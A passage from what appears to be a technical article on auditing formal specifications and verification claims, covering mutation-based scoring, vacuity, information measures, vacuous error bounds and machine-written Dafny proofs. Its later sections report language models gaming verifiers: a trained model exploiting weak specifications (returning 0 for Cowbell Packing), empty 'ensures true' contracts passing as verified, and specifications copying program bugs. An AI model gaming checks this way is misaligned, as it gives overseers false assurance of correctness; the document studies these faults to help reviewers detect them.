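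A small example from Misu and colleagues shows how the number comes about. It concerns `changeCase`, the case-swapping function whose machine-written precondition wrongly excluded characters such as '+'. The contract's postcondition is also weak. It requires a lowercase letter to produce some capital letter, though not necessarily the right one, and for all other characters it allows any result. They compared this contract with an empty one and an exact one on 33 mutants:

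| Specification | Mutants killed | Completeness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (`ensures true`) | 3 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 12 | 0.36 |
| Exact | 31 | 0.94 |

An empty specification accepts every result but still scores above zero, because the verifier, OpenJML, also checks the mutated code for errors unrelated to the specification, such as a calculated value that may be outside the range of valid characters. When OpenJML can't prove that such a value stays in range, verification fails and the completeness rate counts a kill that the specification didn't cause. The exact specification can't reach 1 because two of the 33 mutants are equivalent to the original. For this function, the usable part of the scale therefore runs from 0.09 to 0.94.

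Removing the faulty precondition fixes one of the weak contract's two defects but raises the kill rate only from 0.36 to 0.39. The extra kill comes from another range check that OpenJML can't prove.

For the gateway, a reviewer can avoid this problem by counting a kill only if the tool produces a trace that violates the property, such as an unapproved payment of $5,000. If the verifier timed out on the mutant that reuses approvals and the reviewer counted the timeout as a kill, claim E would score 3/4, and the results would not show the most important gap in the property.

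### Spec-Harness

Misu and colleagues test specifications without running the verifier on faulty code. Their tool, Spec-Harness, uses the verifier to check whether a specification accepts a given input and output. To test whether the specification is strong enough, it mutates the output. For the input 'b', the correct output of `changeCase` is 'B'. The weak contract also accepts 'C', so it would accept any faulty program that returns 'C', wherever the fault is.

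Let ψ be the precondition and φ the postcondition. A valid input i is one on which the original program runs normally, and o is its output. An altered output is written o′, and an invalid input, on which the program fails, is written j. The four scores are:

```
PostCorr = (pairs i, o   where  ψ(i) ⇒ φ(i, o)     is proved) / (pairs i, o decided)
PostComp = (pairs i, o'  where  ψ(i) ∧ ¬φ(i, o')   is proved) / (pairs i, o' decided)
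PreCorr  = (valid inputs i    where  ψ(i)   is proved) / (valid inputs decided)
PreComp  = (invalid inputs j  where  ¬ψ(j)  is proved) / (invalid inputs decided)
```

PostCorr falls if the postcondition rejects correct outputs, and PostComp falls if it accepts wrong ones. PreCorr falls if the precondition excludes valid inputs, and PreComp falls if it admits inputs that make the program fail. For `changeCase`, a postcondition that accepts 'C' as the output for 'b' lowers PostComp, and a precondition that excludes '+' lowers PreCorr. The specification writer can therefore tell which clause to change and whether to tighten or loosen it.

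For each check, the verifier tries to prove both the statement and its negation. If it proves neither within 300 seconds, the check is undecided and is excluded from the denominator, so a timeout never counts as a kill.

The scores depend on the chosen inputs and outputs. Misu and colleagues use five valid pairs per program, with up to five altered versions of each output. They choose the pairs to together cover as many branches and kill as many code mutants as possible. On one of their two benchmarks, the five pairs cover 98.7% of branches and kill 89.1% of code mutants. A wrong clause about a branch that no pair reaches would still go unnoticed.

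People can also do this by hand. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) add ordinary test cases to Dafny programs and have the verifier prove the expected results from the contract alone, not the code. One of their tests searches for 3 in the list [1, 4, 4, 6] and expects −1, meaning "not found". Suppose the contract requires only that if the result is a position in the list, the element there is 3. The test then fails, because the contract also allows a result of 7. For the gateway, a reviewer could write a test that makes two large payments after one approval and expects the second to be refused. Claim E doesn't imply that refusal, so the test would fail and expose the reused approval.

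### What Spec-Harness found

Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications that OpenJML had accepted. Six language models wrote most of them, and two older tools, Houdini and Daikon, generated the rest. 22.7% had no postcondition. More than half of these were just the original program with no specification, which OpenJML accepts because there is nothing to prove. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the code.

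They scored all but two of the specifications, and gave zero on every metric to those with no postcondition or changed code:

| Condition | Share of 14,934 specifications |
|---|---|
| PostCorr at least 0.75 | 65.2% |
| PostComp at least 0.75 | 40.1% |
| Both | 35.6% |

The last row is their joint test of correctness and completeness. The test isn't especially strict, since a specification can pass while accepting a quarter of the wrong outputs.

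Houdini's results show why the four scores should be read together. Houdini starts with a large set of candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. By the usual measure it was the best method, producing verified specifications for 94.2% of the programs on one benchmark and 66.9% on the other. But the verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, which is the fault in claim D. These preconditions also exclude most invalid inputs, so Houdini did fairly well on PreComp, but its specifications passed the joint test on only 2% of the programs on the first benchmark and almost none on the second.

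To validate the scores, two PhD students with seven years of Java experience rated 100 specifications without seeing the results. Their independent ratings agreed closely, especially on completeness. The joint test matched their final judgment of adequacy for 67 of the 100 specifications. Most mismatches involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs. The joint test doesn't include PreCorr, so such preconditions count against a specification only through PostComp, which counts an altered output as rejected only if the precondition admits the input. The figure of 35.6% is therefore only a rough estimate of how many specifications a careful reader would accept.

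Spec-Harness also doesn't check what a method leaves unchanged or which exceptions it throws, and it can't represent methods that modify an array in place. OpenJML's arithmetic ignores overflow and rounding, which can make a score too low.

### Using the scores as feedback

*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's specifications against mutants of C programs. It shows the model the mutants its specification failed to catch and asks for a stronger one, repeating this until the kill rate reaches a threshold or the attempts run out. Using the resulting specifications, it proved 1,022 of 1,421 target properties in open-source programs, compared with 883 for the coding agent Codex. It counts a mutant as killed if the verifier fails to prove some part of the specification, so timeouts may inflate its kill rate too.

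Misu and colleagues gave three coding agents a command that returns the four scores, and asked them to submit once PostCorr and PostComp both reached 0.75. Two were the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex, and the third was VeriAct, which the researchers built themselves. Each agent worked on 120 programs from each of two benchmarks, with and without the command. The final scores came from tests the agents had never seen.

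| Agent and benchmark | Passed joint test, without → with scores | Verified, without → with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 52% → 62% | 86% → 74% |
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 60% → 75% | 88% → 88% |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 57% → 63% | 90% → 88% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench | 23% → 28% | 68% → 45% |
| Codex, FormalBench | 25% → 41% | 74% → 69% |
| VeriAct, FormalBench | 25% → 28% | 87% → 68% |

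All six results on the joint test improved, but only three of the gains were statistically significant: both of Codex's, and Claude Code's on SpecGenBench. Each agent attempted each program only once per condition, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

With the feedback, fewer specifications verified in five of the six comparisons. A stronger postcondition is harder to prove, and the agents had only ten tool calls per program. In 37 cases, Claude Code submitted a specification that met the target scores but that OpenJML couldn't verify. Anyone who compared the agents by verification rate alone would conclude that the feedback had made them worse.

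## Measuring how much a property rules out

A kill rate depends on which faults the reviewer thought to plant. A reviewer can also measure the property on its own by asking what share of conceivable behaviour it excludes. This is useful because a property can pass all the earlier checks and still exclude very little.

### Stronger and weaker properties

The simplest way to compare two properties is by implication. Property P is stronger than property Q if P excludes every trace that Q excludes and at least one more. For example, both formulas from the vacuity check, "there is never a large payment" and "an approval is always on record", are stronger than claim E.

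Implication often can't show which of two properties is stronger. Neither of those two stronger properties implies the other, because a trace with an approved large payment can satisfy only the second and a trace with an unapproved read can satisfy only the first. *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2018) gives a similar example with three on/off signals. Neither "signals a and b are always on" nor "signal c is always on" implies the other, although the first permits two of the eight combinations at each step and the second permits four.

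Ranking properties by entailment makes a contradiction the strongest, because it implies everything. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) uses entailment to order candidate translations of a statement into logic. It classes any candidate that contradicts its context as vacuous, but the accompanying code omits that check.

### The strongest formula that a system satisfies

Vacuity checking tests one stronger formula at a time. *Beyond vacuity* (Chockler, Gurfinkel and Strichman, 2013) searches a larger set of formulas for the strongest one that the model satisfies. The method first rewrites the property so that negations apply only to single propositions, which turns claim E into G (¬large ∨ approved). Replacing "¬large", "approved" or both with "false" gives stronger versions. The search covers logical combinations of these versions, so its result is at least as strong as anything that vacuity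 checking finds.

The combinations can matter. Suppose the gateway's model has two start-up configurations. One caps payments at $500, and the other puts a standing approval on record and never clears it. "There is never a large payment" fails in the second configuration and "an approval is always on record" fails in the first, so a vacuity check finds nothing wrong. But every trace satisfies

G ¬large ∨ G approved

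This is stronger than claim E. It shows that no trace contains both a large payment and a moment without approval, so the gateway's approval test never changes the outcome.

The strongest property that a model M satisfies is the set of exactly its own traces. Even a faulty model satisfies this property, because M ⊆ M is always true. Passing a strong formula is therefore not evidence that a system is safe, and people still need to compare the formula with what they wanted the system to do.

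### Counting traces

Where implication gives no answer, a reviewer can count. The gateway has six possible step types (three actions, with the approval bit at 0 or 1), so there are 6³ = 216 traces of length three. Claim E forbids one step type, a large payment with the bit at 0, and so permits 5³ = 125 traces. If a property permits k of N traces, then

excluded share = 1 − k/N,  information in bits = log₂(N/k)

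One bit means that the property excludes half of the traces, two bits three quarters, and so on.

| Property | Step types permitted | Traces excluded, of 216 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim B (true by construction) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claim E | 5 | 91 (42%) | 0.79 |
| There is never a large payment | 4 | 152 (70%) | 1.75 |
| An approval is always on record | 3 | 189 (88%) | 3 |

When one property implies another, the numbers rank the two in the same order as implication does. They also rank the last two rows, which implication can't compare. But the numbers depend only on the formula, so claims C and D get the same score as claim E. Counting therefore can't replace the checks on the model and the assumptions.

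The percentage also depends on the length of the traces. At length 20, claim E excludes about 97% of them, because a long random trace is very likely to contain the forbidden step. A percentage should therefore be given with the trace length, or replaced by a rate per step, which for claim E is log₂(6/5), or about 0.26 bits. Cavezza and colleagues discuss a closely related rate called entropy, which measures how fast the number of permitted traces grows with length. On their scale, a tautology scores 1 and claim E scores log₆ 5, or about 0.90. Entropy is of little use for properties that a system can always satisfy later. For example, "From some point on, a holds forever" excludes no finite trace, so it scores 1, like a tautology. For such properties, Cavezza and colleagues use a finer measure, Hausdorff dimension, which gives this one 0.

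Counting also treats every step type as equally likely, so the 42% does not measure how often the gateway will block a payment. If an unrestricted agent would make an unapproved large payment at one step in a thousand, claim E excludes traces with a total probability of only 0.3% at length three and 2% at length 20.

The idea is much older than its use in verification. Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory has more content the more possible observations it forbids, and that a theory which no observation could contradict isn't scientific. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, required that one sentence's information include another's exactly when the first sentence implies the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives their two measures, where p(s) is the probability that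 sentence s is true if all possible worlds are equally likely:

cont(s) = 1 − p(s),  inf(s) = log₂(1 / (1 − cont(s)))

For traces, these measures are the share excluded and the number of bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's running example is a census of three people, each male or female and young or old, which has 64 possible results. "Person a is a young male and person b is a young female" leaves four possible results, so it excludes 94% of them and carries 4 bits. A tautology carries no bits, and neither does "17 × 19 = 323", although they add that a person might still learn something from such a sentence. A contradiction carries infinitely many bits. They accept this, calling a contradiction "too informative to be true". This is mostly harmless for verification, because no system with at least one trace can satisfy a contradictory property.

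### Ranking vacuity results by probability

*A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* uses a similar measure to decide which vacuous passes deserve attention. The measure is the probability that the stronger formula holds on a random trace, in which each proposition is true at each step with probability ½. If that probability is very low, it is suspicious that the system satisfies the formula. For "every request is eventually followed by a ready signal", the stronger formula "there is never a request" has probability 0 and gets the highest rank. "Ready signals keep occurring forever" has probability 1 and gets the lowest. That low rank seems right, because many traffic lights, for example, turn green in rotation whether or not a car is waiting, and nobody considers that a fault.

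Most properties used in practice have the form "always ψ", and these have probability 0 or 1 because anything that can fail at a given step will eventually fail on an endless random trace. Ben-David and Kupferman therefore suggest dropping the "always" and measuring how far the probability falls when the formula is strengthened. In claim E, "large → approved" has probability ¾, and "¬large" and "approved" each have probability ½, so the two vacuity results tie. With six equally likely step types, the probabilities are 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2, in the same order, so a permanently set approval bit ranks as more alarming than the absence of large payments. Many reviewers would disagree with that order, which is a reason to treat the ranking as a rough guide.

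The method does better with long lists. Suppose one of ten servers must respond at the step after each request. Deleting one server from the list lowers the probability by only 1/2,048, so a report that this server is unnecessary ranks low.

Calculating the probabilities exactly takes a lot of computation, so the paper also gives a fast estimate that treats the parts of a formula as independent. For the tautology G (p ∨ ¬p), the estimate is 0, although the true probability is 1. This error is described as useful because it moves an oddly built formula to the top of the list.

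### Error bounds above 1

Numerical guarantees can be empty too. "The error rate is at most 2.4" excludes no possible error rate, however sophisticated its proof.

Such statements are common in machine learning theory. A generalisation bound guarantees how well a trained model will perform on new data, given its performance on the training data. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove one for language models that learn from answers a program can check. With probability at least 1 − δ,

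true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)]

Here m is the number of training questions, n is the number of answers sampled per question, and C is the compressed size, in bits, of the change that training made to the model. A larger change receives a larger penalty because it leaves more room for memorising the training questions.

Suppose a model's measured accuracy is 80%, with m = 450,000, n = 64 and δ = 0.05. If the change fits into 5,000 bits, the penalty is about 0.07 and the model's true accuracy is at least 73%. If the change takes 5 million bits, the penalty is about 2.21 and the lower bound on accuracy is −141%, which rules out nothing because accuracy can't be negative.

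Bounds for neural networks used to look like the second case, because the penalty typically grew with the number of parameters. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained informative bounds for networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. Their networks were stochastic, meaning their weights are drawn at random. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that later bounds for large language models also apply to altered versions of the models. One applies to a copy of LLaMA 2 with its weights rounded to 2 bits, and may not hold for the original.

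The amount of data can also determine whether a bound is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that standard bounds for choosing the best prompt easily become vacuous when examples are few, because there are so many possible prompts. It uses more informative starting assumptions to avoid this. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the prediction loss of GPT-2 Small. Random guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits. The bound is 20.11 with 32,000 calibration samples, which is worse than guessing, and 14.84 with 200,000. The second bound is non-vacuous, but it is much closer to random guessing than to the model's measured loss of 7.37.

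Zhu and colleagues set a higher standard by comparing their bounds with the model's accuracy before the training in question. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the bounds exceed that accuracy by 9–51% in four domains, including mathematics and programming, and lie within 6–11% of the measured accuracy after training. They got these bounds by training a model in the usual way and then transferring what it had learned into a tiny set of heavily rounded adjustments. The usual method alone gave vacuous bounds. The guarantee covers only new questions from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't apply if users start asking about something else.

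### Probability intervals close to [0, 1]

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, bound the probability that a language model's response to a given prompt passes an automatic check, such as a toxicity classifier. Their verifier explores possible responses one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time, starting with the most likely, and keeps two totals:

lower bound = total probability of responses found to pass
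upper bound = 1 − total probability of responses found to fail

Before the verifier has explored any responses, its interval is [0, 1], which holds for every model and every prompt. The interval's width always equals the total probability of the responses the verifier hasn't yet resolved.

The baseline for BEAVER was a verifier that samples complete responses and keeps the same two totals. On 300 prompts designed to elicit toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, the sampling verifier's average interval was [0.020, 0.954], which excludes almost nothing. BEAVER's average interval was [0.031, 0.317], and it used about a quarter of the computation. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of a non-toxic response is below 0.9. BEAVER classified 281 prompts as risky and one as safe, and left 18 undecided, while the sampling verifier left 248 undecided.

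The baseline makes sampling look worse than it is. Its computing budget allows at least 78 responses per prompt, and counting the toxic ones would estimate the probability to within about 11 percentage points at 95% confidence. BEAVER's advantage is that its bounds are certain, but only relative to the chosen check. They also hold only for one prompt at a time, a fixed sampling temperature and, in the toxicity test, responses of at most 32 tokens. A narrow interval can also be uninformative about the model, because if the automatic check accepted every response, the interval would shrink towards [1, 1] for any model.

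### Robustness certificates for a constant classifier

A classifier f is robust at an input x if small changes to x don't change its answer:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever the distance between x and x′ is at most ε

A fraud detector that labels every payment "legitimate" meets this condition for every input and every ε. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that a classifier on real-valued inputs can be robust everywhere only if it is trivial, meaning that it gives every input the same label. A certificate that claims robustness at every possible input can therefore hold only for a trivial detector. Any other detector's label must change somewhere between two inputs with different labels, and inputs near that point are not robust.

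A better condition is f(x′) = y, where y is the correct label. The constant detector now fails on every fraudulent payment, but if only 1% of payments are fraudulent, it still passes on the other 99%.

Averages can hide the problem as well. In randomized smoothing, the system adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p under noise of size σ, nobody can change it by moving the input less than

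R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Researchers often report the average of R over a test set, counting wrong answers as 0. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a constant classifier can make this average as large as one likes, given enough noisy samples.

With σ = 1 and 50 samples that all agree, p is at least 0.001^(1/50), or about 0.871, with 99.9% confidence, so R is about 1.13. The constant classifier has this R on every input. If half the inputs belong to its favoured class, its average R is 0.565. A classifier that answers correctly on 90% of the noisy copies of every input averages 0.544. With 100 samples the useful classifier has a slightly higher average, but from 200 samples on the constant one does. In a review of papers from 2020 to 2024, Sun and colleagues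 found ten that claimed the best results with customised models, seven of them based only on this average. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of p instead.

For any numerical guarantee, it is worth calculating what a trivial system would score. This takes little work, and a buyer can ask for that score.

### When the excluded behaviour is harmless

None of these measures account for whether the excluded behaviour matters. "The agent reads nothing unless an approval is on record" forbids one of the gateway's six step types, so it excludes 91 of 216 traces and carries 0.79 bits, the same as claim E. If reads are harmless, this property protects nobody. Carnap and Bar-Hillel knew their measures had this limit. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they write that whether information is scientifically valuable "does not concern us".

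Weighting each trace by the harm it does, for example by its number of unapproved large payments, and computing the share of total harm excluded is a poor way to measure how much harm a property prevents. At length 20, the ban on unapproved reads excludes 97% of the harm by this measure, because nearly every random trace of that length also contains a forbidden read. But an agent could obey the ban and still make an unapproved large payment at every step.

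It is better to average the harm over the traces that the property permits. If p(τ) is the probability of trace τ and h(τ) is its harm,

remaining harm = Σ p(τ) h(τ) / Σ p(τ),  with both sums over permitted traces

If all traces of length three are equally likely, they contain an average of 0.5 unapproved large payments without any property, 0 with claim E, and 0.6 with the ban on reads. The ban raises the average slightly because other steps, some of them harmful, replace the forbidden reads.

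The result now depends on what someone counts as harm. Suppose an unapproved large payment costs $50,000, an unapproved small one costs $900, and approved steps cost nothing. The average cost of a three-step trace is then:

| Property | If reads are harmless | If an unapproved read costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25,450 | $75,450 |
| Claim E | $540 | $60,540 |
| No unapproved reads | $30,540 | $30,540 |

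For a hospital whose agent can open patient records, the second column may be the realistic one, and the property that looked useless is then the better of the two. Cavezza and colleagues object to measures based on probabilities or preferences because these measures depend on arbitrary parameters. That criticism is fair if the goal is to measure a formula's strength. But a safety claim is about harm, and counting all traces alike amounts to assuming that they are equally harmful, which is not a very sensible assumption.

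The probabilities are harder to defend than the costs, since an attacker who controls the agent won't choose steps at random. A reviewer can avoid using probabilities by looking at the worst permitted trace. If reads are harmless, the worst sixty-step trace costs $54,000 under claim E, all of it in small payments, and $3 million under the ban on reads. Someone still has to set the costs, so a vendor that reports such a figure should publish the ones it used. A buyer who would lose more from a leaked record can then redo the calculation.

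## Auditing specifications and proofs written by language models

When a person writes a specification by hand, an empty property is usually an accident. When a language model writes the code, the specification and the proof, and its developers reward it for passing the verifier, an empty specification is the easiest way to succeed. Suppose somebody asks a model for a verified payment gateway and gets this Dafny method:

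```
method Pay(amount: int, approved: bool) returns (sent: bool)
  ensures true
{
  sent := true;
}
```

The method sends every payment, approved or not, and Dafny accepts it. A developer who samples ten programs and keeps whichever one verifies will favour weak specifications like this, even if the model didn't intend to write one.

A model can make the opposite mistake by copying the code into the specification. If the postcondition were `ensures sent`, the method would still verify, but the specification would require the gateway to send unapproved payments. Most measures of strength would rate this postcondition highly because it permits only one output for each input. To find the fault, somebody has to compare the specification with the original request.

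### What "verified" covered in one pipeline

Vempaty and colleagues argue that a single verification rate conflates three questions: whether the verifier accepted the proof, whether the proof refers to a specification, and whether that specification captures the requirement.

Their fast filter addresses the question about reference. It works on projects that keep the specification in its own file. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be a method's postconditions, Ids(Eᵢ) the names that appear in Eᵢ, and Preds(S) the predicates and functions that the specification file S defines. The filter accepts the method if

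n ≥ 1 ∧ ∃i ∃p ∈ Preds(S): p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ)

In other words, at least one postcondition has to mention something from the specification file.

They tried this on a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. They reran the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming exercises, making ten attempts at each exercise.

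| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted attempts with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Accepted attempts that refer to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About 95% of the "verified" HumanEval programs had no postcondition. Dafny still proved some things about them, such as that their loops terminate. Most of the HumanEval attempts (92.6%) also passed the benchmark's basic tests, but the proofs gave no reason to expect this.

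The prompt may explain much of the gap. Its worked example has a method with no postcondition and a test program full of `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model reproduced that pattern. Vempaty and colleagues tested only one model and say their comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

They also warn that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty. The postcondition `ensures r == 2 * x` fully determines the result, yet it fails the filter because it mentions nothing from the specification file. The 1.9% therefore partly reflects a convention for organising files. The 5.3% is easier to interpret, because a method with no postcondition guarantees nothing about its result.

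To study fidelity to the requirement, they used their own pipeline, VCG, which has separate agents for the specification, the code and the proof. VCG counts a component as verified only if the component passes the filter. They ran it on two sets of Rust problems, one of which was the LeetCode part of the benchmark introduced in *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026).

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode) |
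|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

Some of these failures may have come from the translation into Rust or from the test software, so they may not all be specification errors. Passing the tests also didn't mean that the specification was right. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed a comparison of their preconditions and postconditions with the benchmark's own. Most of the other programs probably had correct code but incorrect specifications.

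### When verifier acceptance is the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and the model gradually learns to do whatever scores well. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny code for specifications that came with the tasks. Code that verified received the full reward, and code that only compiled received part of it. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

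Tan then read the model's answers to five logged prompts and found what the thesis calls specification hacking, in which a model exploits a weak specification instead of implementing the intended solution. The Cowbell Packing task required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification defined a function that computes the answer, a·b − a − b + 1, and the model called that function.

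The farm example is less worrying than the Cowbell program, which is useless to everybody. The farm program returns the right area, so its shortcut matters only to someone testing whether the model can program.

Five prompts can show that hacking happens but not how often, and Tan doesn't report a rate. The later results don't establish one either. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful, hard enough and not too revealing. Training on these ended with an average reward of 0.097, compared with 0.539 at the end of the original run. But the new tasks were harder and came from more sources, so hacking explains only part of the difference, and how much is unknown. Later, a 30-billion-parameter model given the verifier's error messages and up to four attempts solved 31.1% of the held-out tasks.

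Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, changed the reward itself. Their models write specifications for existing Dafny programs and earn up to 1 point:

reward = 0.05 (readable output) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × (wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tested)

Each part counts only if the output passed the earlier stages. The wrong outputs come from running the program and having a language model alter the results. For a program that returns the largest number in [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the altered results include 3, 14 and 100. A postcondition that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100.

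Even with this reward, a model early in training could score higher by writing an empty specification than a useful one. `ensures true` verifies, so it would earn 0.50, while a useful specification whose proof fails earns 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give a score of 0 to trivial clauses such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. Outputs that contain `assume` statements or change the program also score 0.

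They tested two parts of the reward on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the wrong-output stage, the model's specifications rejected 19.1% of wrong outputs instead of 22.2%. Without the verification stage, the specifications rejected 29.4%, but fewer of them verified than before training. They didn't test the zero-score rules separately. The largest model's specifications rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs, up from 18.2%, so even these were mostly weak.

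This method treats the existing program as correct. If a gateway sends unapproved payments, "refused" counts as a wrong output, and a specification that requires the gateway to send them gets a higher reward.

### Specifications that copy the bug

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this kind of copying happens. They collected 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They gave each program and its problem statement to three language models, without mentioning the error, and asked for a specification. A faithful specification should make verification fail. Adding up the three models gives these results:

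| Specification | Verification | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the problem statement | Fails, as it should | 676 |
| Wrong in some other way | Fails | 368 |
| Follows the program's error | Passes | 111 |
| Too weak to expose the error | Passes | 74 |
| Impossible to classify | Fails | 501 |
| Invalid syntax | Not attempted | 979 |

Only a quarter of the specifications were faithful. Of the 185 that let an incorrect program pass, 111 reproduced the program's error, more than were too weak. A search for empty properties would have missed those 111.

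The categories are approximate. An automatic procedure assigned them by running each specification on up to 40 test cases, and it agreed only moderately with human judgment. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning mode, which may have hurt the results.

In one study of 500 correct programs, the models' specifications verified 22.7% of the time when the models saw only the code, 18.5% when they also saw the problem statement, and 9.3% when they saw the statement and just the function's signature. A team that tuned its prompts for the highest verification rate would therefore end up withholding the problem statement from the model. One program computes the number of cells in a rhombus as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded immediately. Given the problem statement too, it wrote a recursive definition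 closer to the problem's wording, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof.

Anyone who commissions or reviews machine-written proofs can guard against these faults in five steps.

### Step 1: Fix the specification before the code

A specification written before the code can't copy the code's errors. Writing the specification is also where a model needs the most help. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of problems but an adequate specification for only 57.2%. These results are from May 2026, so newer models may do better.

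A language model that writes code and proofs must be unable to change the specification it is given. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that receives a problem with its Dafny specification and writes the code and proof. A program checks that every original precondition and postcondition remains, and a text filter rejects constructs that bypass the verifier. A second language model looks for subtler tricks, such as rewriting a predicate so that it is always true.

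Checking that the original clauses are still present doesn't show that a specification means the same thing. `ensures Approved(payment)` looks the same after somebody redefines `Approved`, and adding `requires false` leaves every original clause in place but makes the postconditions vacuous. For its benchmark results, AxDafny counts a solution only if the supplied specification and definitions are unchanged. Keeping them in a file that the model can't edit would be simpler.

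AxDafny verified 127 programs for easy and medium contest problems. Breen and colleagues then ran the programs on the contest's own tests, where 38 passed and 89 exceeded the time or memory limit. None gave a wrong answer, although some of the 89 might have if they had been allowed to finish.

A specification that is settled early can still be flawed. Tan's model exploited specifications it hadn't written, and Breen and colleagues had to correct 14 of their 250 after a language model reviewed them.

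### Step 2: Separate the authors

If one model writes the specification and the code in the same session, it may misread the requirement once and repeat the mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had two agents work separately from the eligibility rules for 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age. One agent turned the rules into a Dafny predicate, the other wrote code to decide who is eligible, and Dafny checked whether the predicate and the code always agreed.

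When both agents received the same list of facts extracted from the text, 50 of 52 proofs succeeded on the first attempt. This is weak evidence that the rules were right, because neither agent had to interpret the text. When each agent read the text for itself, agreement fell to 59.3%, even though both were GPT-4.1-mini. The newest pair of models Maji tried agreed on only 34.4%. Agreement also fell as the rules became more complicated, and the GPT-4.1-mini agents agreed on only 2 of the 13 texts with eight or more conditions.

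A failed proof is useful here because it shows a person where to look. If the policy requires approval for "payments of $1,000 or more" and one agent writes `>` where the other writes `>=`, the proof fails and somebody can check the policy. If a single agent had written both, it might have made the same mistake twice, and the proof would not have exposed it.

Some of the disagreement was built into the experiment, because one agent had instructions to read literally and the other to consider the clinical intent. The experiment also had no answer key, so agreement doesn't show that either agent was right. Two copies of one model may well share a misreading. Using different models should make that less likely, though this study can't confirm it.

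In one case, separation failed in a more basic way. The second agent had never seen the contents of the first agent's predicate, but its code just called the predicate, so the proof succeeded trivially. A text search for the predicate's name caught this. Declaring the predicate as ghost code, which Dafny uses in proofs but never runs, would have prevented the call.

### Step 3: Reject trivial clauses

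A script can reject methods with no postcondition, clauses such as `ensures true` and `requires false`, and keywords that bypass the verifier. If the specification is in a separate file, the script can also apply Vempaty and colleagues' filter and send whatever fails it to a person for review, since some of it will be legitimate.

This step is worth doing mainly because it takes almost no work and these faults do occur. In an early internal audit of VCG, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the filter, though Vempaty and colleagues say they would need the original records to validate the figure.

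A script of this kind misses clauses that are weak without looking trivial. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition is `ensures result >= 0`. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the right answer is 462, but a method that always returns 0 also verifies. The benchmark containing this specification had labelled it strong.

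### Step 4: Test the postcondition on wrong outputs

VeriContest checks postconditions with a tool called Post2Exe, which turns each one into a Rust program and runs it on valid inputs paired with wrong outputs. If the postcondition accepts a wrong output, it is incomplete. The wrong outputs come from flawed versions of the code and from direct changes to correct results, with a median of 2,610 per problem.

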